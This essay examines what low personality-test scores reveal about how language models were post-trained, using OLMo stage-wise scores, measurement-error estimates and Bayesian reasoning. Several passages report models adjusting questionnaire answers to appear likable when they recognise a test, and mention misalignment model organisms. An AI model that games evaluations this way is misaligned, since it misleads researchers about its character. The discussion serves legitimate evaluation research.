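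The experiment provides limited evidence about current assistants because the models are small, the researchers trained each version only once, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning. It also provides little evidence about neuroticism, since the researchers varied only text about AI and the Big Five scores hardly differed even between the base models. Removing anxious diaries and advice columns from pretraining might affect neuroticism much more.

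### Scores after each stage of post-training

Even if post-training lowers a score, it consists of several methods, and most developers release only the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases OLMo models from the stages in between. Plisiecki and colleagues report that the large movements on scale A in these models come with supervised fine-tuning, and that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning refine the result. Their published scores give a more mixed picture:

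| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | .24 | .48 | .47 | .48 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | .56 | .52 | .57 | .56 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | .56 | .50 | .55 | too few usable answers |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | .55 | .46 | .46 | .38 |

The "Think" models reason at length before answering. Many of the changes in the table are small enough to be noise. A scale's standard error of measurement is roughly

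$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1 - \alpha}$$

The published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about .10 for post-trained models and .12 for base models. With alphas of .87 and .62, respectively, the standard errors of measurement are about .035 and .075. A score change between two post-trained stages must therefore exceed about .10 to be distinguishable from measurement error, and a change from a base model to a post-trained one must exceed about .16.

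The only change at the supervised stage that passes this test is in OLMo 2 13B, which became twice as likely to claim distress and faults. This is good evidence that example conversations can change how a model describes itself, but not that they reduce claims of distress.

The clearest fall points to a different stage, reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 32B Think dropped from .55 to .46 with supervised fine-tuning and from .46 to .38 with reinforcement learning. A later release, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, scored .25 after reinforcement learning, but Plisiecki and colleagues list no earlier stages for it. If it came from the same base model and went through the same early stages, about .21 of its total fall of .30 happened after supervised fine-tuning. This type of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, so it can rarely reward calm directly. Perhaps a model that has learned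 to reason before answering is more likely to take into account that it is a program when it rates "I am tense".

Supervised fine-tuning is more consistently linked to scale B, which measures claims of warmth and contentment. Scores on B rose during that stage from .14 to .72 in OLMo 2 13B, from .53 to .72 and .68 in the two Olmo 3 7B models, and from .51 to .62 in Olmo 3 32B Think. The OLMo models, at least, therefore seem to take on a contented character when they are trained on example conversations.

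This evidence comes from two generations of one developer's model family, and only three training sequences have a score at every stage. Supervised fine-tuning always comes first, so it is the stage that turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. Another method might cause just as large a jump if it came first. The stages also use different data as well as different methods, so a shift at one stage could come from the content of the example conversations rather than from learning by example.

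A competing suggestion is that models' flattering answers come from preference training, the final step of training. *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, a Neuroscience News summary of the study by Salecha and colleagues, reports that the researchers think this is probably the source. In the OLMo sequences, preference optimisation changed scale A by .05 at most. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because scale A doesn't measure how answers shift when a model recognises a test, and developers collect preferences in different ways.

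### Other explanations for a low score

A developer may fine-tune its model on conversations that another company's assistant wrote. The new model could pick up that assistant's even temper, and its low neuroticism score would then be mostly a trace of the other company's training. This could also mislead researchers who compare scores across training stages. If training on people's preferences had made the first assistant calm, the second model would learn that calm during supervised fine-tuning, and its own preference training would appear to have no effect on the score. To test whether models pick up temperament this way, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on conversations from a low-scoring and a high-scoring assistant, after removing anything that resembles a personality test.

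A hidden system prompt is another possible cause when researchers test an assistant through a company's service, because they may not see the company's instructions. When Tice and colleagues added one sentence telling Llama 2 7B that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, its rate of harmful choices fell from 44% to 19%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for their own unfiltered model, so the effect is hard to predict. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by running open models themselves, if they check whether the chat template adds a default prompt.

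The training data may include the test itself, since popular questionnaires are all over the web, often with scoring keys that show which answers count as healthy. Researchers often check for this by rewording the items, as Salecha and colleagues did, and this exposes memorised answers. But the fine-tuned models in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* changed their answers on a questionnaire that shared no items with their training data. A model could likewise learn from familiar tests how a well-adjusted person answers and apply this to new ones, so a low score on new items could still be an effect of the familiar tests.

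How strong that effect is in practice is unclear. The researchers trained their models only on questionnaire answers. In a developer's dataset of 2.15 million conversations, the same 36 items would make up less than 0.002%. A more informative test would add different numbers of questionnaires to ordinary post-training data and measure how many it takes to change the scores.

Text about AI assistants also remains a possible cause. Tice and colleagues' results weaken it as an explanation for differences in dark-trait scores after post-training, but not for the low scores that all assistants share. Every model in their experiment had the same post-training, so the experiment can't show how low the scores would be if the post-training examples had no AI assistant in them.

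### How far a low score should shift an opinion

Low scores are common among assistants, which makes them poor evidence about any particular method. Suppose it is unknown whether a developer used method M, and both possibilities seem equally likely. Suppose also that 95% of models trained with M score low on psychopathy, and so do 90% of the others. (These rates and the others in this example are invented.) By Bayes' theorem, a low score changes the probability that the developer used M from 50% to

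$$P(M \mid \text{low}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

A score that isn't low would be more informative than a low one. Only 5% of models trained with method M and 10% of other models would have such a score, so it would lower the probability that a model was trained with M from 50% to 33%.

Testing more models raises the probability only slowly. Ten low scores from models that either all had M or all lacked it would raise it to about 63%, and only if the scores were independent. Ten models from one developer usually share data, raters and sometimes a base model, so their scores are weaker evidence than ten independent scores.

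A measurement before and after training can be much stronger. If scores fall sharply in 60% of models trained with M and only 10% of models trained in other ways, then observing a sharp fall gives

$$P(M \mid \text{fall}) = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.10} \approx 86\%$$

This inference depends on sharp falls being rare in models trained without M. Suppose that changing the answer format between the base model and the assistant produces a sharp fall in 40% of models, independently of training. A fall would then appear in 76% of models trained with M, because $1 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.76$, and in 46% of the others. Observing a fall would raise the probability that a model was trained with M to only 62%.

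Researchers know least about how often models trained in other ways score low. Estimating this rate requires training several copies of one base model, each by a different method, on conversations with the same content, and testing them in the same format before and after. Repeating each training run would show how much scores vary by chance. Testing each copy's behaviour would show whether more than the score had changed.
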